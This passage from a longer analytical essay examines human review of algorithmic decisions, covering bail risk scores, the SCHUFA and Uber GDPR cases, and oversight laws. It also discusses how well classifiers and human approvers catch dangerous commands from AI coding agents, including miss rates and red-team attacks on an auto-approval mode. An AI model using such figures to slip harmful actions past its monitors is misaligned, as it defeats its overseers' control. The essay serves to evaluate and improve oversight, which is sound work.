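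Accuracy didn't fall over the 150 images, unlike in Anthropic's study. The galaxy participants had nothing else to do and could win a bonus for accuracy, whereas a developer facing a permission prompt wants to get back to work. Approval by habit may depend less on the number of cases than on whether reviewing is someone's main task, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

Pesenti and colleagues also show that deferral methods can unintentionally produce lopsided queues. In a set of chest X-rays, 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three methods each referred about 10% of all images to a person, but between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital that tests its radiologists on an ordinary mix of X-rays would not learn how they perform on this queue.

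### Judges who overrule the score

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects, that judges often overrule them, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. Their search wasn't exhaustive, and nearly all the studies come from the United States.

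*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the best-designed test, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, a judge had to choose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return. The trial randomly varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, along with its recommendation. Judges' choices matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. Seeing it therefore had a small effect on their choices, and it didn't significantly reduce mistakes.

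Random assignment let the researchers compare mistakes without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose judges see scores for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another group of 1,000. Because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges with scores release 620 people who then behave well, and judges without scores release 600, the judges with scores wrongly required bail from about 20 fewer people. Adding the difference in the number of released defendants who misbehave gives the full difference in mistakes.

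Following the recommendation alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. In the cases where judges didn't see it, the recommendation was cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judges required it 25.2% of the time. Following it would have meant requiring cash bail from many more people who would have behaved well without it. The main comparison gives equal weight to requiring bail unnecessarily and to releasing someone without bail who then misbehaves, so someone who cares much more about preventing violence could reach a different conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and don't present these as the trial's final results.

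*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) suggests that human reviewers often do worse than the score they overrule. The study compared bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with a score that released the same share of defendants as each judge did. When they overruled the score, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their exceptions at random. Overall, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

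The two results can both be true, because a score can rank defendants well and still come with a bad threshold. Angelova and colleagues tested only the ranking, by holding the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a recommendation together with its threshold, which was stricter than the judges were. In Dane County, moving the threshold might have helped more than showing judges the score, but the trial didn't test that.

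About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the score when they overruled it. They had about as much experience as the other judges and overruled the score about as often, for similar defendants. The main difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the score left out. The other judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and jailed more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

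Just 10% of the judges could tell what Meehl called a broken leg, a decisive fact the score leaves out, from an irrelevant detail such as a tired face. The study covered only 62 judges, so that is about six people.

Some judges also overrule a score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges tended to give young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk, more lenient sentences than recommended. An earlier version of the paper found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

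### When a recommendation changes the decision but not the evidence

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a June 2011 Kentucky law that makes it possible to separate the effect of a risk score on judges from the effect of a recommendation. Judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, and the law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of the people in them without money bail.

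A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk, and one with 14 as high risk. The law changed the recommendation for the first defendant but not the second, while the points meant the same as before. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% across the low-risk and moderate-risk groups. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look, so Albright removed that effect from her estimate. For cases near the cut-off, she attributes a 30–40% rise in these decisions to the recommendation itself.

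Her explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge. People can blame a judge when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits, so this influence may not last.

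Judges err by being too strict and developers by being too lenient, partly because each tends to avoid the mistake that has consequences for them. A judge can get into trouble for releasing the wrong person but rarely for jailing the wrong one. A developer who refuses a command loses time immediately, while approving one almost never has visible consequences.

### Whether people and scores do better together

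Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. In tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, the combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, though chance could explain the difference.

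The most useful result for enforcement is that people and AI together beat either alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better. A bank therefore can't assume that a reviewer's second opinion will help. If she is less accurate than the score on the cases she sees, her corrections will on average do harm.

Most of these experiments predate current models, and very few gave each part of a task to whichever was better at it, the person or the model. The average is therefore weak evidence about a well-designed division of work, but it is a reason to be cautious about simply having a person review a model's output.

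The cases that reach a reviewer can also be especially hard for people. Bondi and colleagues chose the uncertain photographs in their experiment so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their 198 participants were right on 58% of these photographs when they saw no message from the model, and on 62% when they knew only that the model had passed the photograph on. On the photographs the model got wrong, participants were right about half the time, and 42% of the time when they saw only the model's wrong answer.

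This weakens the earlier calculation that people were right on nearly four-fifths of the model's mistakes. That figure came from the full set of photographs and from volunteers with more practice. In uncertain cases, the animal is often far away or hidden, and neither a person nor a model can see it well.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring a reviewer can do more harm than having none. He surveyed 41 policies that let public bodies use algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them, and he argues from the research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They don't notice when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of safety, and agencies can use it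 to defend tools that the public would otherwise reject.

In *Loomis*, the court accepted COMPAS partly because judges remained free to disagree with its scores. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that freedom does little to protect defendants.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and present evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification and reject it.

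Green's argument requires only that people fail to correct the score, whether or not they obey it. A judge who overrules the score at random also fails to correct it. The argument therefore isn't refuted by the reply that judges plainly don't defer to scores, or by the evidence that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say should calm fears of automation bias in the courts.

The child-welfare workers who noticed incorrect scores are a better reply, because they did what Green says people can't do reliably. So are the few judges who beat the score in Angelova and colleagues' study. These examples show that oversight can work, but they don't justify a policy that requires oversight without checking whether it does, so Green's demand for evidence still stands.

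His remedy doesn't hold existing human decisions to the same test, although judges working alone may be less accurate than judges with a score. If an agency has to prove that a new tool is safe but doesn't have to examine its current practice, it may keep the worse of the two for years. A fairer rule would compare both on the same past cases.

Anthropic and Green have similar evidence that human review is weak, but Anthropic treats it as a reason to let a classifier decide, and Green treats it as a reason not to use a system that depends on review. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the system is acceptable without a reviewer. A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands may be good enough for a hobby project with backups, but a score with that miss rate may not be good enough to decide who goes to prison. Adding a reviewer who catches 5% of its misses wouldn't change that.

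### What separates useful review from approval by habit

People who design review processes usually recommend giving reviewers a short queue, enough time, evidence that the score leaves out, and the authority to refuse. They also recommend planting occasional test cases to check that reviewers are paying attention. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much better than others.

A short queue probably helps, but it isn't enough. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, but even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The hospital study also suggests that people pay more attention to alerts when there are fewer of them. Neither study randomly assigned people to short or long queues.

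There is better support for giving reviewers evidence beyond the score. In a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite, AI predictions didn't improve decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. The judges who beat the score seem to have used facts it lacked. A permission prompt for deleting a branch would provide such facts if it listed who created the branch and when they last changed it. Most users won't look up this information themselves if the prompt shows only the command.

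When reviewers see a score also affects whether they catch its errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice. Participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, ask to see it, or wait for it. Across the three designs combined, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so a company that judges its review screen by user satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

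The waiting design is also some evidence that time helps, since people had a chance to think before they saw an answer. But people don't necessarily use a delay to think, and a developer who has to wait ten seconds for every prompt may read email instead.

The authority to refuse is the least tested condition. The child-welfare workers had this authority and often used it. Albright's results suggest that reviewers also respond to how much blame they could face for each choice. But neither study varied reviewers' authority while keeping everything else the same. A company could test this by requiring one randomly chosen team to give written reasons for refusals and another to give them for approvals.

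Airport security has long used planted cases, with software adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure attention. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer, and the volunteers then missed fewer rare targets. That was a laboratory search task, and Anthropic used its planted commands only to measure people, so nobody knows yet whether the same practice would help users of coding agents.

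Planted cases can also identify the good reviewers. Someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands on average has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more out of ten. Ten planted commands spread over a few weeks would be enough to distinguish that reviewer from one who catches nine in ten. But the planted commands have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize the tests rather than dangerous commands.

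### What review costs

Human review can be the largest cost of running an automated system. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, and the language model 20–25%. This is one case, reported second-hand by someone whose company sells software for such systems.

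Interruptions also slow people down. Anthropic says that among companies using its Team and Enterprise plans, people who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. They may already have been more productive, so the gain from auto mode could be smaller.

Reviewer time per harm prevented is more informative than time per review. In an invented example, 100 of a million commands are harmful. Reviewing each command for ten seconds takes about 2,800 hours. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers stop about 14 harmful commands, which works out to roughly 200 hours for each one.

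Suppose a written rule instead picks out the 10,000 commands that can't be undone, including 50 of the harmful ones, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each with the relevant facts on screen. That takes about 830 hours. If she catches 80% of the harmful ones, she stops 40, about one for every 21 hours of review. This takes less than a third of the time and prevents almost three times as much harm.

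This plan fails if the reviewer catches far fewer than 80% of the harmful commands she sees. If she caught 13.6%, she would stop about seven, with roughly 120 hours of review for each one, and half of the harmful commands would never reach her. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate in a small trial with planted test cases before it hires a team to review 10,000 commands.

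## Who answers for the decision, and when a score counts as one

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about a loan that a score can count as a decision in law even when the firm that produced it only sells it to the company that acts on it. The court's reasoning depends on what people do with a score, so calling the score advisory doesn't help. A company that has a reviewer consider a score before acting on it therefore can't assume that the score no longer decides anything in law.

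### The SCHUFA judgment

A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, and it told her that her score was 85.96%. It described its method in general terms but withheld the facts it had used and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

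In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court treated this right as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

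The judges found that SCHUFA's scoring met all the conditions. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the referring German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a credit score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

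The judges applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part, and not to the bank's refusal. An employee at the bank may well have looked at OQ's application, but that doesn't make SCHUFA's score a human decision if banks nearly always follow it.

The court also wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand this information from SCHUFA, since SCHUFA wouldn't have made the decision. The bank couldn't provide it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

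An advisory score is supposed to leave the decision to a person. After SCHUFA, a court deciding whether the score itself counts as the decision has to look at what that person usually does with it. A contract can't settle the question, and neither could a warning like the one Eric Loomis's judge received about how Loomis's scores were not meant to be used.

"Almost all cases" is a crude measure of how much a score influences decisions, though. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, loan officers would have refused 90 of those 95 without seeing the scores, because the applicants' incomes were too low, so the score changed about five outcomes. At the second, the officers would have refused only 30, so the score changed about 65. The refusal rates are identical, and only an experiment that hid some scores could reveal the difference. An applicant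 can't run that experiment, so a court probably can't expect her to meet a stricter test than one based on refusal rates.

Nathan Genicot raises another difficulty in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The same SCHUFA score could count as a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the buyer uses the score.

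The judgment's implications are less clear for a company that calculates its own scores. The court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties, and a bank with an in-house model has the information that OQ's bank lacked. For such a company, the main question is whether the employee who acts on the score contributes anything to the decision.

The judgment didn't ban credit scores either. Article 22 permits an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's introductory notes give monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So European law sometimes accepts a system that blocks automatically and offers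 an appeal. That arrangement may be enough for a bank that can fix a wrong block within the hour.

### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. It was the second-largest GDPR fine at the time. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

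PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes Uber software that monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings and acted when a driver crossed a threshold. A suspicion of fraud led to temporary deactivation. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low.

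The Dutch authority objected that nobody looked at a case before the driver lost his income, not that Uber scored drivers or removed them. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't properly told drivers that software was making these decisions, and a driver who doesn't know this has little reason to ask for a person to review his case.

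Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it didn't make them permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The authority disputes the last claim for deactivations over low ratings. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, which could be far more numerous. The authority hasn't published a total, so it is hard to check whether few drivers were affected.

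Even a brief suspension can be serious for the driver. If he earns €150 a day, a three-day suspension costs him €450. As with the refused rent payment, the right threshold depends on whether the company counts that loss, and it has little reason to do so unless a law or regulator forces it to.

No court has yet reviewed the regulator's decision against Uber, and the fine may be reduced or overturned. Uber is also contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, those fined had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

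Even if it survives, the decision won't establish how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. An older case against Uber addresses that question more directly. Drivers had sued over permanent deactivations for alleged fraud, which Uber said its staff had reviewed. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted the review, in which two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic. The presence of a person therefore can't be the whole test.

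### How much human involvement is enough

A ride-hailing platform that wants to avoid Uber's mistake might have its software suggest suspending a driver for fraud and give a reviewer ten seconds to confirm. The reviewer sees the fraud score and the driver's name but not his trips. She is allowed to refuse but almost never does. Whether she counts as the decision-maker, and what happens if she doesn't, depends on where the driver works.

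| Law | Does her click make it a human decision? | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Forbidden, unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Probably not | Generally allowed, if the driver is informed and can get a human review |
| California's privacy regulations | No | Allowed with notice, and with either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
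| EU Platform Work Directive | Doubtful | Forbidden |

Article 22 doesn't define human involvement. In a draft from March 2025, the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when a case requires it. The platform's reviewer formally has this power, but she can't tell when to use it because she can't see what the driver did.

The UK's act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Assessing this includes considering how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The test is close to the European one, but the consequences for a solely automated decision are much milder. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by a British law firm, explains that a UK company can now justify such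 a decision by its own legitimate interests, which isn't possible under Article 22. The company must then tell people about the decision and let them contest it before a person. The firm warns that Uber's old process might not have been legal in Britain either. On the Dutch authority's findings, it would probably have failed because Uber gave people too little information.

California's regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, contain the most precise test of human involvement. A human is involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The platform's reviewer fails this test because she looks only at the score. The test fits the evidence on reviewers fairly well, since those who improved on a score usually had facts the score didn't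 reflect.

The definition also gives companies a reason to hire reviewers. If the reviewer passes the test, the technology no longer counts as automated decision-making under these regulations, and the company no longer has to notify people or let them opt out. A company can earn this exemption through careful review, but it can also write a procedure that describes careful review and then give staff ten seconds a case. Regulators have to find out which is happening.

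The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, is the strictest of the four. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. The people who oversee the algorithms must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. They need that protection because a reviewer who refuses to suspend a driver costs her employer money if the driver turns out to be a thief. But if an account is stolen at 3 a.m., or a driver seems to be drunk, the account stays active until somebody is available to decide.

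Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include many used for credit and employment, so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias. A developer can meet these requirements with a well-designed interface even if the customer's staff never use it, so the act also requires the customer to assign competent people with the necessary authority. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.

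For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This may help less than it seems. If each person caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, two working independently would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). In practice they would probably catch fewer, because mistakes that are hard for one person to spot tend to be hard for another.

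Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a much lower bar for a score's influence, covering any AI output that assists in an important decision and could alter the outcome. Almost every advisory score qualifies. Under this test, a company doesn't reduce its duties by adding a reviewer for show. But a bank whose loan officers weigh the score carefully has the same duties as one whose officers simply follow it, so the law doesn't reward careful review either. The state's legislators revisited the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

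Europe may loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a company may fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This matters most for the contract exception. Under the current wording, a driver can argue that automatic suspension isn't necessary for his contract because an employee could have checked his trips, and the amendment would remove that argument. PPC Land, which still described the text as a proposal in August 2026, notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under it.

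### The tools that SB 947 leaves out

Most of these laws regulate scores according to the decision they feed into, largely regardless of the kind of model. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, so replacing a neural network with a fixed rule such as "deactivate below 4.6 stars" does not exempt a system from it.

The AI Act treats scoring a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank could use the same algorithm and much of the same data to predict who will default and who is using a stolen identity, but only the default model would count as high-risk.

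SB 947, a 2026 California bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, draws a similar line with a list of excluded tools: spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, and tools that manage identity and access. Its predecessor, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

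A modern spam filter is a learned classifier with a threshold, like a model that ranks job applicants, so the exclusions can't rest on how these tools work. The difference is that the filter scores messages rather than people. It would also be impractical to have someone approve each of the thousands of connections that a firewall blocks in an hour. The laws above likewise have little bearing on a coding agent's blocked commands, because a classifier that stops Claude Code from deleting a branch may waste a developer's time but doesn't evaluate her.

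Access management is the hardest item on the list to defend. Suppose a home-care agency pays its carers by the visit, and they see their visits and record their hours in an app. On Monday the agency's access tool rates one carer's sign-in as high-risk because she has a new phone, and locks her account. Nobody reviews the case until Wednesday, and she loses two days' pay. She is in nearly the same position as a suspended Uber driver, but the software that locked her out is one of the excluded tools.

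There is a good case for excluding it anyway. The tool was checking whether the person signing in was her, and it did not assess her work. If a thief had been using her password, a delay of even a few minutes could have exposed her patients' addresses. Most people in her position would prove their identity with a phone call and be back at work within the hour.

Platform workers cannot do their jobs without access to their accounts. Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud by switching off their accounts, and a company in its position could describe the software that did so as an access-management tool. An exclusion that depends on what a tool is called encourages companies to do this.

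The exclusion is also hard to apply when someone uses the tool's output for a purpose other than controlling access. For example, the carer's manager might see that the tool has locked her account four times this year and dismiss her as a security risk. A court could reasonably say that the tool is excluded whatever anyone does with its output, or that the exclusion covers only its use for controlling access. SCHUFA points towards the second reading, because the consequences in that case also came from what someone else did with the score.

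Other American rules handle this better. California's privacy regulations also exclude firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters, but only if they don't replace human decision-making. Colorado's 2024 act excluded a similar list of tools, except when one was a substantial factor in an important decision. Under either condition, the law still excludes the firewall but might cover the carer's two-day lockout.

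A time limit would be simpler to follow. The tool could lock an account at once, as security requires, but a person would have to decide within, say, four working hours whether the lock should continue. The employer would pay for any time lost to a mistake, which would give it a reason to set the threshold well.

### Explanations and appeals

People can contest a decision much more effectively if they know how the system reached it. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check had rated their credit as poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If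 the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

This goes further than the Wisconsin court went for Loomis, who never learned how COMPAS weighted his answers. National courts have also begun to apply the duty to credit scores. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

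The duty is easy to meet for a hand-weighted score. Fernandez's system could list the points each feature of a request added. A company with a learned score can change one fact at a time and run the model again, which might show that a customer would have passed with one fewer late bill. This accurately describes how the model behaves near her case, but she can't tell from it whether late bills deserve so much weight.

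An explanation also does little good unless somebody can act on it. Robodebt's formula was simple enough for anyone to understand, but a caller who spotted the mistake still needed an official with the power to cancel the debt.

Appeals provide that person, but often too late. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and to answer a request for review within two weeks. A driver who earns €150 a day could lose €1,500 over those ten working days before anyone replies. For this reason, the directive also requires a human to decide on the suspension before it takes effect.

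People also have to know they can appeal. A survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Uber's drivers had help from a human rights organisation and a Swiss group that specialises in obtaining people's data. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

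### Better decisions or more signatures

Critics of these duties think they mostly produce formal sign-offs. A law can require a reviewer with training and authority, but an inspector who visits a year later will see only job descriptions, training certificates and a log of clicks, so companies will supply those. Since most reviewers in the studies caught few of the harmful commands or improved little on the score, critics expect the duties mainly to slow decisions and put a person's name on them.

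Putting a reviewer's name on the decision can also do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for its failures, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, despite having had little control. The reviewer with ten seconds per driver fits this description. If a suspended driver sues, the platform can point to the reviewer's signature, although the platform chose the threshold, hid the trip records and set the pace.

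The two European cases give some protection against this, because responsibility fell on an organisation in both. SCHUFA had to answer for scores that other companies acted on, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not the engineers who set the thresholds. A reviewer's signature wouldn't have moved the responsibility to her in either case, but it might have helped the company if a regulator had accepted it as meaningful involvement.

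Defenders can point out that the duties work partly by making it more expensive to act on weak evidence. Suppose a platform's fraud flags are right 2% of the time, a missed fraud costs it €100, and it ignores what drivers lose. If suspension is automatic and costs the platform nothing, it acts on every flag. If the law requires a review that takes €5 of staff time, the platform pays for 50 reviews, or €250, for each real fraud. It then makes sense to act only on flags that are right more than 5% of the time, so many innocent drivers are never considered for suspension, even if the reviewer confirms every flag she sees. But this depends on the review taking real time. If the platform can satisfy the law with a click that costs five cents, it spends only €2.50 on reviews for each real fraud and will keep acting on every flag.

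The duties to inform and explain help in a different way, by letting outsiders discover mistakes. The French drivers' complaint led to three Dutch fines, including one for failing to inform drivers properly, and the authority says that Uber has since stopped the automatic deactivations. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports Uber's statement that it ended them years ago and now provides human review and a way to dispute a decision. The complaint and the law behind it plausibly contributed to the change. No published figures show whether Uber's current reviewers suspend fewer honest drivers than the software did, so we don't know whether the change improved the decisions.

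That is also the main weakness of the legal tests. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires a company to find out how often its reviewers correct a wrong score or overrule a correct one. California's test comes closest to what seems to make review useful, but it too specifies what the reviewer must know and do, so a conscientious reviewer can meet it and still be wrong more often than the score. A regulator could close much of this gap by accepting human involvement as meaningful only if the company has tested its reviewers on cases with known answers and kept the results. The platform with the ten-second reviewer would then have to show how many innocent drivers she had saved from suspension, rather than just her log of clicks.

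## How to evaluate a system that blocks, flags or refers

Testing reviewers on cases with known answers shows how accurate they are, but the outcome for a suspended driver also depends on steps before and after the review. Written rules determine which cases the model scores, a threshold determines which of those reach a reviewer, and an appeal may change the result a week later. An evaluation has to measure the outcome of the whole process and compare it with what would happen otherwise.

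Suppose a coding agent issues 100 harmful commands. Allow rules let 30 of them run unchecked, and a classifier with a 17% miss rate stops 58 of the other 70. The system as a whole therefore misses 42% of the harmful commands, even though the classifier misses only 17% of those it checks. That is much better than relying on users who catch 14 of the 100, but worse than keeping written rules that already stop 70.

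A fair comparison also changes only one part at a time. Wu and colleagues ran most of the approval systems they compared in the same test program and swapped only the approval step. The program reversed each blocked command and gave the agent the reason so it could try something else, as it would in real use. Auto mode ran inside Claude Code with its own rules, so the surrounding program may explain some of the gap between it and the others. Caper, their own system, also ran inside Claude Code as the only gate, which allows a closer comparison with auto mode.

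### Replay and silent running

The easiest test is to replay past cases. A bank runs the system on last year's payments, using only the information the bank had when each payment arrived, and compares the system's decisions with which payments turned out to be fraudulent. It can try 50 thresholds in an afternoon. It can't use the newest payments, because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute a fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat describes a model built at the end of December whose latest test data came from October.

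Replaying old records can't show how anyone would have reacted to a different verdict. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains when this matters for AI agents. If a person checks only the finished work, the threshold doesn't change the agent's record, so one set of records can test every threshold. But if the system refuses a command halfway through, the agent does something else next. The old record doesn't contain that action, so testing this kind of system requires running the agent again.

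In silent running, the new system scores live cases and logs what it would have done, while the existing process still decides. This reveals practical problems that replay misses, such as missing data, slow responses or 900 blocks on a day when the bank expected 90. It also shows where the two systems' decisions differ. If they match on 99,000 of 100,000 payments, any difference in accuracy comes from the other 1,000, so investigators can compare the systems by checking a random sample of those. Silent running is safe because it doesn't affect customers, but for the same reason it can't show how thieves and reviewers would adapt once the system is in use.

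### Planted cases, and how many are enough

Harmful cases are so rare that running the system silently won't turn up many quickly. A company can plant its own, but where it plants them determines what the test measures. Anthropic swapped the text on the tester's screen, which measured whether a person would refuse the command. To test a whole system, a company would have an agent issue the command in a disposable copy of its servers, so that it goes through the rules, the score and the reviewer. The company can use planted cases to estimate the miss rate for that kind of harm, but not precision, because it chose how many harmful cases to include.

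Small test sets give very uncertain answers. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, for example, rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. Suppose the true miss rate is *p*. In 95% of samples of *n* cases, the share of misses will fall within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of *p*. Nine misses out of 52 fit any true rate from about 9% to 30%, because for rates outside that range, nine would be a surprising result. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

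| Harmful cases tested | Misses | True miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 200 | 34 | 12% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 15% to 19% |

If 100 actions in a million are harmful, collecting 1,000 real examples requires checking ten million actions and recognising every harmful one. The confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for harmful actions that nobody noticed.

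Even if a system catches all *n* harmful cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hospital that wants the same confidence that fewer than one harmful command in 1,000 gets through would need its system to catch all of about 3,000 planted commands. Repeated runs of a case don't count as new cases, so Chatrath and colleagues keep them together. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on auto mode came from 72 scenarios, so they rule out a success rate above roughly 4% across such scenarios. Ruling out a rate above roughly 0.4% would take 720 separate scenarios.

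### Outcomes that a gate hides

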